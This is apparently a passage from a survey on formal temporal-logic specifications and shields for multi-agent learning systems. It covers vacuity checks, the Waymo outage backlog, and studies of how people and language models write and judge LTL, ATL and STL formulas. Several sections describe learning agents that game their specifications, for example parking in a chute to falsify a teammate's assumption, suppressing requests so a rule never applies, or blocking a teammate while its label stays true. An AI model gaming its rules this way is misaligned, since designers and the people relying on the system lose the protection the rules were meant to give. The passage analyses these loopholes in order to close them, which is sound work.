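Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, build shields of this kind for a single agent. They use GR(1), a restricted form of LTL for which a program can compute a strategy in polynomial time. A GR(1) specification has the shape

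assumptions about the environment → guarantees by the system.

Each side can contain starting conditions, rules about single steps, and goals of the form GF p, which means p must hold infinitely often. In the corridor, a delivered parcel stays delivered, so F doneB and GF doneB mean the same thing.

Their shield keeps the agent in states from which it can still meet all its goals, as long as the assumptions hold. If the environment breaks an assumption during a run, a program repairs the specification:

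1. It weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened.
2. It checks whether the agent can still meet every guarantee under the weaker assumptions.
3. If not, it weakens the guarantees as well, using examples of how the environment could defeat them.
4. It computes a new shield from the repaired specification.

One test involves a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, and it must stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two rules conflict, and the program weakens the first to

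G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump).

The agents trained in an environment where the assumption held and then ran in one where it could fail. The rewards are negative because they count costs such as electricity, so values closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Reward after the change | Runs that met the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| learning agent, fixed shield enforcing both original rules where possible | −747 | 0% |
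| learning agent, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| fixed controller computed from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |

The last column shows that the adaptive shield complied fully with the weakened rules, at a much lower cost than the fixed controller. Those rules no longer require pumping when high water and methane occur together, so a mine could flood during a long methane leak without violating either rule. The repair assumes that an explosion is worse than a flood, which is a judgement about the mine that cannot be derived from logic.

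Georgescu and colleagues also tried a version that requires high water to be cleared again and again. The program reported that no strategy could guarantee this, because methane might stay forever and the pump could then never run. They had to add the assumption

GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane),

under which methane is absent for two steps in a row infinitely often. No finite run can show that this assumption is false, so the monitor can only warn that such a gap in the methane has not occurred for a long time.

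The shield keeps liveness achievable but does not enforce it. An agent can stay where it is without losing the ability to reach its goals, so it still needs a reward for reaching them. The researchers leave multi-agent systems to future work.

### Rules that never apply

Suppose robot B can send a radio request when it needs an aisle, and the designer requires robot A to give way:

G(askB → X yieldA).

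The empty trace { }, { }, { }, … satisfies this formula vacuously, because B never sends a request. If a learning team gets more reward when A drives straight through, B can learn to stop sending requests and wait at the entrance indefinitely. A safer trigger is a condition B doesn't choose to signal, such as having stood at the entrance for three steps.

Engineers who verify computer chips met this problem early. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes Beer and colleagues, who found that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They also found that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

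A vacuity check replaces part of a formula with something stronger and tests the system again. In the example, a program can replace "X yieldA" with "false", which turns the formula into G ¬askB. If the team also satisfies this stronger formula, the part about yielding made no difference. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that such checks are now standard in commercial model checkers, the programs that test whether a system satisfies a formula, but finds no equivalent for the hand-written checks that developers put around AI agents.

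Some vacuity can be detected from the specification alone, without a system to test. Suppose another designer bans radio use in the warehouse with the rule G ¬askB. The two rules together mean the same as the ban alone, so the rule about yielding adds nothing. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* defines a specification as inherently vacuous if it can be simplified without changing its meaning. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, the documentation of a verification tool, notes that vacuity in practice often comes from such combinations of requirements.

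For learning agents, the engineer should run the check on the trained policies as well as on the model used to compute the shield. The model allows B to send a request, so the rule is not vacuous there, but it becomes vacuous if B learns never to send one. A vacuous pass can also be harmless. "If two robots come within 0.6 m, both brake" ideally never applies, so somebody has to decide whether an unused rule indicates a problem.

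### Agents that make their assumptions false

A rule of the form "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" is true whenever the assumption is false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares such a rule to a coach's promise to win a match if no player gets injured, which the coach can keep by injuring a player.

Their formal example is a system that receives requests r and answers with grants g:

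(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

The assumptions are that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before it has been granted. The guarantee is that every request is granted one step later. A system that never grants anything satisfies this formula, because after the first request the environment must either stop making requests or repeat one that hasn't been granted, and either choice breaks an assumption.

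Programs that compute strategies from formulas have produced strategies that satisfy the specification but defeat its purpose. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a maze of two rows and three columns, where only the middle column connects the rows. The first robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right cells. It may assume that the second keeps visiting the lower left and upper right cells, and so never blocks the middle forever. A standard tool computed a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to move up, then occupies the lower left cell and stays there. This makes the assumption false, because the second robot can no longer reach the lower left cell, so the first robot satisfies the specification without visiting its own goal cells again.

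Majumdar and colleagues fix this by requiring that, after every finite run, the second robot still has some way to meet its goals. Their algorithm then produces the intended strategy, in which the robots take turns in the middle column. Its running time grows at the same rate as the standard algorithm's.

The new condition concerns what could still happen, so it is not a property of single runs, and removing possible runs can make it false. If an engineer turns the computed strategy into a shield that leaves the agent several moves, an agent that learns to use only some of them may still block its teammate.

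Bloem and colleagues review several other fixes and find that each falls short. GR(1) tools use a stricter reading of "if … then", under which the system must keep its step-by-step guarantees at least until the environment breaks a step-by-step assumption. This rules out the system that never grants a request. But if the guarantee changes from "a grant in the next step" to "a grant eventually", that system is allowed again, because it doesn't violate the guarantee at any particular step.

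A related problem arises when somebody else breaks the assumption. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the formula no longer requires anything, and the system may serve none of them. Some methods therefore rank outcomes that meet the guarantee above those that don't, even after the assumption has failed. Others tolerate a limited number of breaches if the system has enough time to recover between them. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) arranges degrees of cooperation in a hierarchy and puts meeting the guarantees ahead of helping the environment meet its assumptions.

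The loophole is more dangerous when the assumption is a teammate's obligation. An agent usually can't change the weather, but it shares space with its teammates and can get in their way. Suppose B is obliged to deliver its parcel, and the designer writes A's obligation as

F doneB → FG a1,

meaning that if B ever delivers, A must eventually return to cell 1 and stay there. A reaches the chute at step 2 and parks in it. B can never deliver without a crash, so A has met its obligation. If A is rewarded only for its own parcel, it has no reason to leave.

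Bloem and colleagues mention the safeguard of accepting an assumption only if the environment can meet it whatever the system does. They consider this condition rather strong, and it is often too strong for a team. B cannot guarantee its delivery alone, because A can always park at the chute, so the assumption that B will deliver fails the test even though the team needs it.

The designer of a team, unlike the designer of a single machine, also controls the teammates. The specification can therefore require both A and B to do their parts, rather than requiring A to do its part only if B does. The contracts that Adalat and colleagues use require both parts unconditionally, so one agent's breach does not release another from its obligation.

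### Labels that leave something out

In the Pressure Plate task, the runner must always have a way back through the doors its teammates hold open. The team's formula relies on the proposition B_k, which means the runner can get back to the near side of door k. Adalat and colleagues compute B_k by searching for a path from the runner's cell to that side. The search treats walls and closed doors as obstacles but ignores teammates, even though an agent in the simulator cannot enter an occupied cell.

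Suppose door 0 is one cell wide. Holder 0 keeps it open, the runner passes through, and the other holder steps into the doorway and stays there. The runner is trapped, but B₀ is true at every step, so the formula holds. The paper doesn't report that this happened in training, but its safety proof would still be correct if it did, because the proof is about the label, not whether the runner can leave.

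Treating teammates as walls would create the opposite error, because the label would then assume that they never move out of the way instead of that they always do. B₀ would become false whenever a teammate crossed the doorway, even for one step, so the formula would forbid ordinary traffic. A label computed from an ATL formula, "the runner and the holders together can bring the runner back", would be closer to the intention, although a team that can make way may still not do it.

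The RWARE warehouse task has a similar gap. The team must keep a label true for every robot. A robot's label is false when the robot is unloaded, stands directly in front of a robot carrying a requested shelf in the queue, and stays there after the step. Because the label covers only unloaded robots, a robot that picks up an unrequested shelf and then stops in the queue can block deliveries forever without making the label false.

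Such labels are useful because they replace a hard question with one a program can answer quickly. An engineer can look for gaps by listing what the program ignores and asking whether an agent could exploit each item, with particular attention to teammates because they also learn.

### Models that leave something out

The abstract model of the environment can also be wrong. A shield computed from a model that ignores wheel slip allows two robots to stop just short of each other, and on a wet floor they slide and crash.

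Georgescu and colleagues used the video game Seaquest to measure what happens when a model fails. In the game, a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. Their original specification assumes that oxygen falls by one unit per step. After training, they changed the game so that oxygen fell twice as fast once it reached 48 units.

| Shield | Reward in training | Reward after the change | Runs that kept the oxygen rule after the change |
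|---|---|---|---|
| computed from the original model | 224 | 0 | 0% |
| adaptive | 225 | 59 | 100% |
| computed in advance from the corrected model | 262 | 76 | 100% |

The fixed shield had enforced the oxygen rule in every training run. After the change, it failed every time because it let the submarine go to depths from which it could no longer return. The adaptive shield detected the faster oxygen loss, corrected its model and dropped the requirement to rescue divers at two of the depths.

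Two constrained-learning methods also kept the oxygen rule in every run, but they had become so cautious that their rewards were only about 20 both before and after the change. The shield cannot enforce rescues, so the percentages cover only the oxygen rule, and a submarine that stayed near the surface would also score 100 per cent.

The repair worked here because the monitor could observe the oxygen level and the change did no harm before the shield adapted. It would not prevent the first crash of a robot that can detect a wet floor only by crashing.

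### One vehicle's rule in a whole fleet

A rule that works for one machine can fail when many follow it at once. Suppose each driverless car must stop when it is unsure and stay put until a remote operator clears it:

G[unsure_i → (stopped_i W cleared_i)] for every car i.

Suppose ten operators each answer one request a minute. If the cars send nine requests a minute in total, they rarely wait long. If they send 15, the backlog grows by five a minute, and after 20 minutes 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes ten minutes to answer. Every car still satisfies its formula, even those blocking a junction.

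Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, has not published its rules as formulas, but its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes what went wrong. The cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and in some cases the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

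Other accounts support this explanation and describe the consequences. The Voice of San Francisco, covering a city hearing in March 2026, reports 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars that entered the affected area. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, and one city official spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's line for first responders. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. It also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

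Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

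A specification for the fleet would need a rule about the cars as a group. For example, it could let at most 20 cars block traffic at once, like the cap on robots in the warehouse aisle. This cap can conflict with the rule for single cars. If 20 cars are already blocking junctions and another becomes unsure in the middle of one, the single-car rule may require it to stop while the cap requires it to keep moving. The designer then has to provide another option, such as pulling over before the junction, more operators, or a limit on how many cars may enter the area.

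A Waymo manager told the hearing that the company can now inform its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals do not have to contact remote assistance (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This removes the known cause of the backlog, but other events can affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see fireworks, Waymo's cars were again part of severe congestion. The mayor has since asked California for proof that such fleets can handle large incidents (ABC7 News, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

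### Checking a specification before training

Several checks can expose these gaps before any agent starts to learn. The simplest are to look for a trace that satisfies the specification and a trace that violates it. The requirements contradict each other if no trace satisfies them, and they forbid nothing if every trace does.

A realisability check determines whether the agents have a strategy that satisfies the specification whatever the environment does. In the mine, this check showed that the requirement to clear the water depended on an unstated assumption about methane. The check finds requirements that are too strong but not ones that are too weak, because a weaker specification is easier to realise.

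To look for weakness, an engineer can ask a model checker for a run that satisfies the specification and also contains something unwanted. For the corridor, the query

G ¬collide ∧ G ¬doneB

immediately returns a run in which both robots wait. The method finds only the failures that somebody thinks to ask about.

A vacuity check finds rules that never apply, but not missing ones. Certora warns that passing the check doesn't show how much of a system's behaviour a specification covers, and recommends mutation testing to measure that. The engineer makes a small change to a well-behaved system and checks whether the specification rejects the result. In the corridor, changing one move turns the orderly handover into the head-on swap, which G ¬collide accepts, so the test reveals the missing clause. Kupferman (2006), in *Sanity checks in formal verification*, treats vacuity and missing properties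 as related problems that the same kind of analysis can address.

Mutation testing covers only the changes the engineer or program tries, and it can't create a fault that the model can't represent. If the model doesn't include wheel slip, no mutation of the robots' moves will reveal that the shield needs a longer braking distance.

People can also review examples of runs that the specification accepts and runs that it rejects. This is one of the few ways to compare a formula with what its author wanted, provided that the reviewers understand what they see, which the next section examines. Reviewers should see the full joint states, not just the labels. In a list of labels from Pressure Plate, B₀ is true throughout and nothing looks wrong, but a picture of the grid shows the runner stuck behind a teammate. Reviewers can check only a small sample of the possible runs, and that sample may not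 include the dangerous ones.

Simulation with quickly trained agents also shows how agents behave when they pursue a reward. It can reveal that B has stopped sending requests or that A parks at the chute, even if nobody suspected either. Agents trained for longer or on a different reward may still find loopholes that these missed. The simulation must also be as large as the real system. With ten cars and ten operators, every request gets an immediate answer, so no backlog can form.

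## Do people and language models write and read these formulas correctly?

A reviewer who misreads a formula cannot tell whether it matches what its author wanted. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began studying such misreadings (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing LTL, and an audience with some knowledge of the logic did not spot it.

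### Errors in reading and writing LTL

The study consisted of four rounds of surveys over two years. In the first, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote questions and answered one another's, which showed where people disagreed. The later rounds used the most revealing questions, with 57 students, 29 researchers and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Of the 29 researchers, 22 worked at least partly in formal methods, the field that uses logic to verify systems. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a trace satisfied a formula. Most of the questions were about a panel of red, green and blue lights.

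| Group | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Every group made more mistakes when writing formulas than when reading them. Not all the mistakes were failures of logic, since the researchers accepted that the English had another reasonable reading for 18 of the 285 formulas that the 57 students wrote. For example, "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on at some time or that it changes from off to on.

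The main misconceptions look like this in the corridor:

| Misconception | Example | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| An "always" is taken for granted. | atA → X ¬atA, for "whenever A is at the chute, it is gone one step later" | The formula restricts only the first two steps. |
| "Until" does not need its second part. | (¬atB) U doneA, read as allowing A never to deliver | A must deliver eventually. |
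| "Until" ends its first part. | (¬atB) U doneA, read as requiring B to be at the chute when A has delivered | B may still be elsewhere. |
| "And" means "and then". | atA ∧ atB, for "A is at the chute, and then B is" | Both robots are there at once. |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". In the corridor, this omission would disable the rule because A starts in cell 1. That makes atA false at step 0 and the first formula in the table true, even if A later parks at the chute forever. Half of the 57 students, nine of the 11 who thought aloud and two researchers made the first misreading of "until".

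Another mistake is harder to see. Participants had to write a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first". Several wrote

F(red ∧ X G ¬red).

They apparently took "eventually" to pick out the first time the light is on. In fact any time will do, so the light can flash on and off repeatedly as long as it finally stays off. The trace { }, {red}, { }, {red}, { }, … satisfies the formula because of the second flash. A correct version is

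(¬red) U (red ∧ X G ¬red),

which keeps the light off until its only appearance. Twelve of the 57 students made this mistake, as did three of the 11 and two formal methods researchers. Greenman and colleagues also found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

The questions were short and artificial, and the students all took the same course at one university. Participants also worked without a program that could check what their formulas meant. Such a program would not catch every error, because an engineer who builds the same misunderstanding into both the formula and the system gets no counterexample.

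### Judging what a formula guarantees

A reviewer of a safety specification has to decide whether every trace that satisfies a formula is acceptable, which is harder than deciding whether one trace satisfies it. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people on the harder task, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and an STL specification for the blue team. Blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never moved. For each specification, participants chose one of three answers:

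- Every plan that satisfies it wins.
- No plan can satisfy it.
- Some plan satisfies it but loses.

A specification that requires blue to reach the flag within 20 steps and stay away from red doesn't guarantee a win, because blue can satisfy it by stopping at the flag. A reader may still call the specification valid if they picture a sensible plan, in which blue goes on to carry the flag home.

Each person judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. The average score was 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged 50 per cent.

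Participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In a safety review, wrongly accepting a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets a dangerous specification through.

People were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but their confidence was high whether they were right or wrong, with no significant difference.

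The researchers presented each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but neither the format nor the specification's complexity, measured by the number of symbols (17 to 49) and the depth of nesting, significantly affected their accuracy. Complex specifications showed a slight trend towards more errors, and all the specifications tested were simple compared with what a working robot needs, so the study doesn't rule out that longer ones cause more errors.

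Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable or made similar claims. None had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

### Practice with example runs

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve performance with active learning, a teaching method in which students work on a problem instead of only reading about it. They recruited 55 people for a similar game. A blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red one, and participants judged whether an STL specification guaranteed this. With two possible answers, guessing would score 50 per cent.

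Participants in the active conditions had to support each answer by drawing runs on the map. They needed three runs that satisfied the specification and won to call it valid, or one that satisfied it and lost to call it invalid. In one of these conditions, a program also rejected any run that violated the specification.

| Condition | Average score | Standard deviation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
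| no runs required | 62% | 13 points | 20 minutes |
| runs required, no feedback | 66% | 16 points | 36 minutes |
| runs required, with feedback | 67% | 16 points | 40 minutes |

Accuracy averaged 65 per cent overall, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and did not differ significantly between conditions. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier 45 per cent, because that test offered three answers. The bias towards "valid" did not clearly recur, since accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the specification was valid.

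Without feedback, 34 per cent of the runs people drew violated the specification they were meant to illustrate. But when a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They could draw three winning runs and still miss a losing one. For example, if one in twenty permitted runs loses, three runs chosen at random all win 86 per cent of the time.

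One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot wanted to be caught. If the rules made that impossible, the participant only had to check whether the robot could fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such edge cases, and testing whether lawyers or auditors, who look for them for a living, are better at it.

### Professional engineers, training and tools

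Most participants in the two STL studies were volunteers from the general public, with an hour or less of practice at the task. Their scores are weak evidence about an engineer who has worked on one kind of robot for years, has a model checker and will be blamed for a mistake. Siu and colleagues make this point and add that experts usually work with specifications through tools and seldom check them by hand. In earlier research on Z, another specification language, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

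The studies suggest that a formula can be hard to check even when every symbol in it has a definite meaning. The 29 researchers in the LTL survey already knew the logic and still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. None of the three studies tested formulas about what a coalition can guarantee, or how well people divide a requirement among agents.

Later work has turned the list of misconceptions into a training tool. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, describe a free website that generates multiple-choice questions. It starts from a correct formula and makes wrong answers by applying a known misconception. For "whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later", the correct formula is

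G(engine → F headlight).

One wrong answer omits G, as people do when they take "always" for granted, and another omits F, as people do when they overlook "eventually". A learner's wrong choice therefore suggests what they have misunderstood. The site then shows a trace on which the chosen formula and the correct one differ, and it sets more questions on mistakes the learner keeps making.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent wrong. The most common mistake, as in the earlier surveys, was assuming an unwritten "always", which accounted for 29 per cent of the errors. Choosing a formula from a list is easier than writing one, and these counts don't measure whether people improved with practice.

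### Language models as authors

An engineer can also describe a requirement in English and have a language model write the formula. Aruta and colleagues tested this for ATL, the logic of what coalitions can guarantee. Two experts wrote 1,100 English requirements with their formulas, and three annotators reviewed them. Many of the requirements are deliberately awkward. Some leave words out, as in one that says a drone can guarantee that it will return to base "and the rover can too". Others have the same ambiguity as the sentence about agents and breaches, and a model must give both formulas for these.

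The researchers used 765 pairs to fine-tune small models (train them further on the task) and 218 to test all the models. Each score is the share of test requirements that a model translated correctly.

| Model | Instructions only | With seven examples | Fine-tuned, with seven examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (commercial) | 0.69 | 0.86 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 (commercial) | 0.61 | 0.84 | not tested |
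| Qwen-Coder-7B (small, open) | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Qwen-3B (small, open) | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

With 218 test items, each score is uncertain by about 0.06, so the best small model and GPT-5.4 are effectively tied. A company can run the small model on its own computers and keep its requirements private. The fine-tuned models had an advantage, though, because the same two experts wrote the training and test sentences.

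Ambiguous requirements were much harder for the models. On sentences with one reading, the leading systems scored between 0.85 and 0.88. On the 31 test sentences with two readings, GPT-5.4 scored 0.68, the fine-tuned Qwen-Coder-7B 0.63 and the fine-tuned Qwen-3B 0.33. The models often returned only one reading or merged the two. Getting both formulas is useful to an author because it reveals an ambiguity they may have missed in the English sentence.

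### Why the strongest models were poor judges

This accuracy was difficult to measure. A program first compared each answer with the reference formula, ignoring differences in spacing, capitalization and operator notation. That test is too strict, because a correct answer may use a different name for a proposition. When GPT-5.4 worked from instructions alone, 69 per cent of the answers eventually counted as correct had failed this test.

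A program cannot simply test the remaining formulas for logical equivalence either, because two formulas may use different names for the same fact, such as "discharged" and "patient_discharged". Aruta and colleagues therefore had language models judge whether each answer kept the meaning of the reference. To check these judgments, two experts labelled 599 answers, deliberately including many on which the models' judgments differed.

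Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, agreed with the experts on 82 per cent of these answers, GPT-5.4 on 57 per cent and GPT-5.2 on 51 per cent. The two GPT models were too strict about names. They often rejected answers with new names that clearly came from the original sentence, despite instructions to accept them. Where both rejected an answer that Llama accepted, the experts accepted it 160 times and rejected it 26 times. GPT-5.4 was just as strict with its own translations, scoring them 0.63, while Llama scored them 0.86.

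The researchers conclude that the models best at translating were the worst at judging. But six judges are too few to establish a general rule, and Gemma-2-27B, another open model, agreed with the experts on only 59 per cent of the answers. The narrower practical lesson is that a model's skill at writing formulas is no evidence that it can grade them.

At least one of the experts' labels is questionable. One requirement said that a help desk must keep a request pending until somebody supplied a missing detail. The model swapped the two sides of every "until". All six judges rejected the answer, but the experts accepted it after discussion. Under the standard definition, the swap changes the meaning, because "supplied U pending" is true if the request is pending at the first step, whatever happens later.

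### Specifications that run as monitors

Some specifications for teams are sets of rules that a program evaluates while the agents act. In the Event Calculus, a logic for writing such rules, each rule specifies which event starts or ends a condition. Once started, a condition continues until an event ends it. In a voting protocol, for example, under one rule the condition "agent V has voted aye" starts when V casts that vote while voting is open. The program can then infer from the agents' messages who has voted, who is obliged to act and who has broken a rule.

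In *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote specifications of this kind for seven applications. Three were protocols for negotiation, voting and argument between agents. The others covered shipping, city transport, activities in surveillance video and clinical guidelines. The handwritten versions contained 9 to 32 rules each. The models received a description of the language and its syntax with a few examples, then an English description of one part of the system at a time. Each model wrote every specification five times.

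The researchers ran the generated and handwritten rules on the same data and compared the periods when each condition held. They measured the match with the F1 score, which is 1 if the periods match exactly and falls with both missing and extra time. Claude's rules scored 1 in negotiation, voting, transport and surveillance, and just under 1 in shipping. GPT-5's rules scored 1 in argument. The researchers had no data for the clinical guidelines, but the text of the generated rules was almost identical to the handwritten version.

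Those are the best results for each application, and no model was best in all of them. An engineer without a handwritten version to compare with cannot tell which model is right. The English descriptions were also precise and often numbered the conditions, so whoever wrote them had already done much of the specification work.

Small errors in the text had large effects. In the argument protocol, a concession takes effect if it is not objectionable or if nobody objects to it. Claude sometimes turned this "or" into "and", so many valid concessions had no effect. In the voting protocol, Gemini left out the rule that clears the votes before a new round, so an agent that voted aye in one round and stayed silent in the next would still count as a supporter, which could change the result.

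A whole specification is also likely to be correct only if accuracy per requirement is very high. If a specification has 20 requirements and a model translates each correctly with probability 0.86, independently of the others, all 20 are correct only 5 per cent of the time. With probability 0.99, the figure is 82 per cent.

### A correct translation of the wrong requirement

Even a perfect translation preserves any omissions in the original requirement. If the author of the corridor rule forgets to forbid swaps, the resulting formula won't forbid them either.

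Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification meets the users' needs. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who attributes nearly all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than to errors in implementing them.

The labels can also defeat a correct translation. In Aruta and colleagues' dataset, the reference formula for the drone and the rover is

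⟨⟨Drone⟩⟩ F at_base ∧ ⟨⟨Rover⟩⟩ F at_base.

Both halves of the formula use the same proposition, at_base. If the labelling function makes at_base true whenever either machine is at the base, the second half is true while the drone is there, even if the rover is stuck elsewhere. The rover needs its own proposition, but a model that reproduced this formula exactly would get full marks.

### Translating the formula back into English

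Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, argue that translation in a single step has a ceiling, because people leave out time limits and conditions that no translator can recover. Their method asks the author to check the result:

1. A language model translates the requirement into an STL formula.
2. A second step translates the formula back into English. It works from the formula, so that it does not simply repeat what the author wrote.
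3. The author accepts this version or explains what is wrong with it.
4. The model revises the formula, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

In one example, a blind had to remain closed for the next five minutes. The model first wrote F_[0,300] closed. Translating the formula into English made the mistake obvious, because it only required the blind to be closed at some point in the next 300 seconds. After a correction, the model wrote G_[0,300] closed.

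The main test used 500 requirements written by experts, and other language models simulated the author. In a separate study, people used the system for 40 requirements with each translator.

| Translator | Correct at first attempt | Accepted after corrections, simulated author | Accepted by real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
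| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 97.5% |

Accuracy depended on the content of the corrections. When the simulated author said only that the formula was wrong and asked for another attempt, accuracy was 10 to 27 points lower in the four models tested. The smallest model could not use corrections at all. Experts examined 634 formulas that the automated system had accepted and found that five were wrong.

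The results with real users are harder to interpret because they count accepted formulas, not correct ones. Ye and Yin acknowledge that acceptance doesn't prove that a formula matches its author's intention. The results also appear to conflict with the capture-the-flag study, where people judged specifications no better in English than in symbols, but the two tasks differ. An author who meant "throughout" can immediately see that "at some point" is wrong, but has to imagine a 
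disaster to notice that a correctly worded rule still allows it.

### Showing the author a run

Runs can expose what wording conceals. Suppose the author wants robot A to be at the chute in exactly one step, and the model makes the mistake with "eventually" described earlier:

F(atA ∧ X G ¬atA).

The author could check it in several ways:

| Check | What the author sees | Is the mistake visible? |
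|---|---|---|
| translation back to English | At some step A is at the chute, and after that step it is never there again. | Only to a careful reader, because the sentence sounds right. |
| an example of a permitted run | A goes to the chute once and leaves. | No. |
| a run on which two likely formulas differ | A goes to the chute, leaves, returns and leaves again. | Yes. |
| a counterexample to something that should follow | The same run, if the author has added "once A leaves, it never returns". | Yes, but the author has to think of the extra statement. |

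An ordinary example can mislead in the same way as the three winning runs in the active-learning test. The most informative run satisfies either the formula or a plausible alternative, but not both. A program can search for such a run, and the author only has to decide whether it should be allowed. Prasad and colleagues' tutor already shows learners runs of this kind. An authoring tool could use the tutor's list of misconceptions to generate alternatives to a formula that a person or a model has just written, but it would find only the mistakes on that list.

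For STL, Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people runs with a robustness value just above zero. If the rule is to stay 0.5 m apart, the person who wrote it would see two robots pass at full speed with 0.51 m between them, and might decide that the limit should depend on speed.

Pictures and explanations can make a formula easier to follow. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes having the language model explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula represents, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. An explanation from the model that wrote the formula may describe what the model was asked for instead of what the formula requires.

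A single crash-free run cannot show whether A alone or A and B together must be able to prevent a crash, because it is compatible with both ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬crash and ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ G ¬crash. The author needs to see a strategy for the teammate, such as B driving left until it hits A. If the author says A should be safe even then, the requirement is the first formula, and the corridor has to change. If the author says B would never do that, the requirement is the second formula, and B needs an obligation of its own.

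## What can be specified for teams of language-model agents?

Suppose three language-model agents produce a report. A researcher writes it, a checker compares it with its sources, and an editor publishes it. The designer wants the editor to wait for the check:

(¬publish) W checked.

This has the same form as the corridor rule that keeps robot B off the chute until robot A has delivered. It is much harder to check, because these agents exchange text and call tools (programs that search the web, edit files or send payments) instead of moving between cells.

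The corridor has 144 joint states. The report team has far more, because its joint state includes every document and message, and a 20-word message from a vocabulary of 1,000 words could take 10⁶⁰ forms. No program can list that many states, so nobody can compute a classical shield over them. The agents also work at their own speeds, and messages can arrive late or out of order. If two agents take ten steps each, their steps can interleave in 184,756 ways. A program can decide whether robots have collided by comparing two cell numbers, but it has no comparable test for whether something has been "checked".

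### Propositions that need a judge

Tool calls are the easiest events to label. In *MENTOR* (2026), a specification language for agents that use tools, each proposition refers to one tool and a true-or-false test on the call. For example, the proposition "publish" could be true whenever the editor calls the publishing tool. If a tool returns free text, the designer has to list the possible labels in advance, and something must choose one for each result.

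The survey *SoK* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, a system that turns the messages of a conversation into atomic propositions and checks them against formulas in past-time LTL, which refer only to what has happened so far. Such a formula can require an alarm within a set number of steps, but it cannot directly limit the rate of false alarms over a moving window because the logic has no arithmetic.

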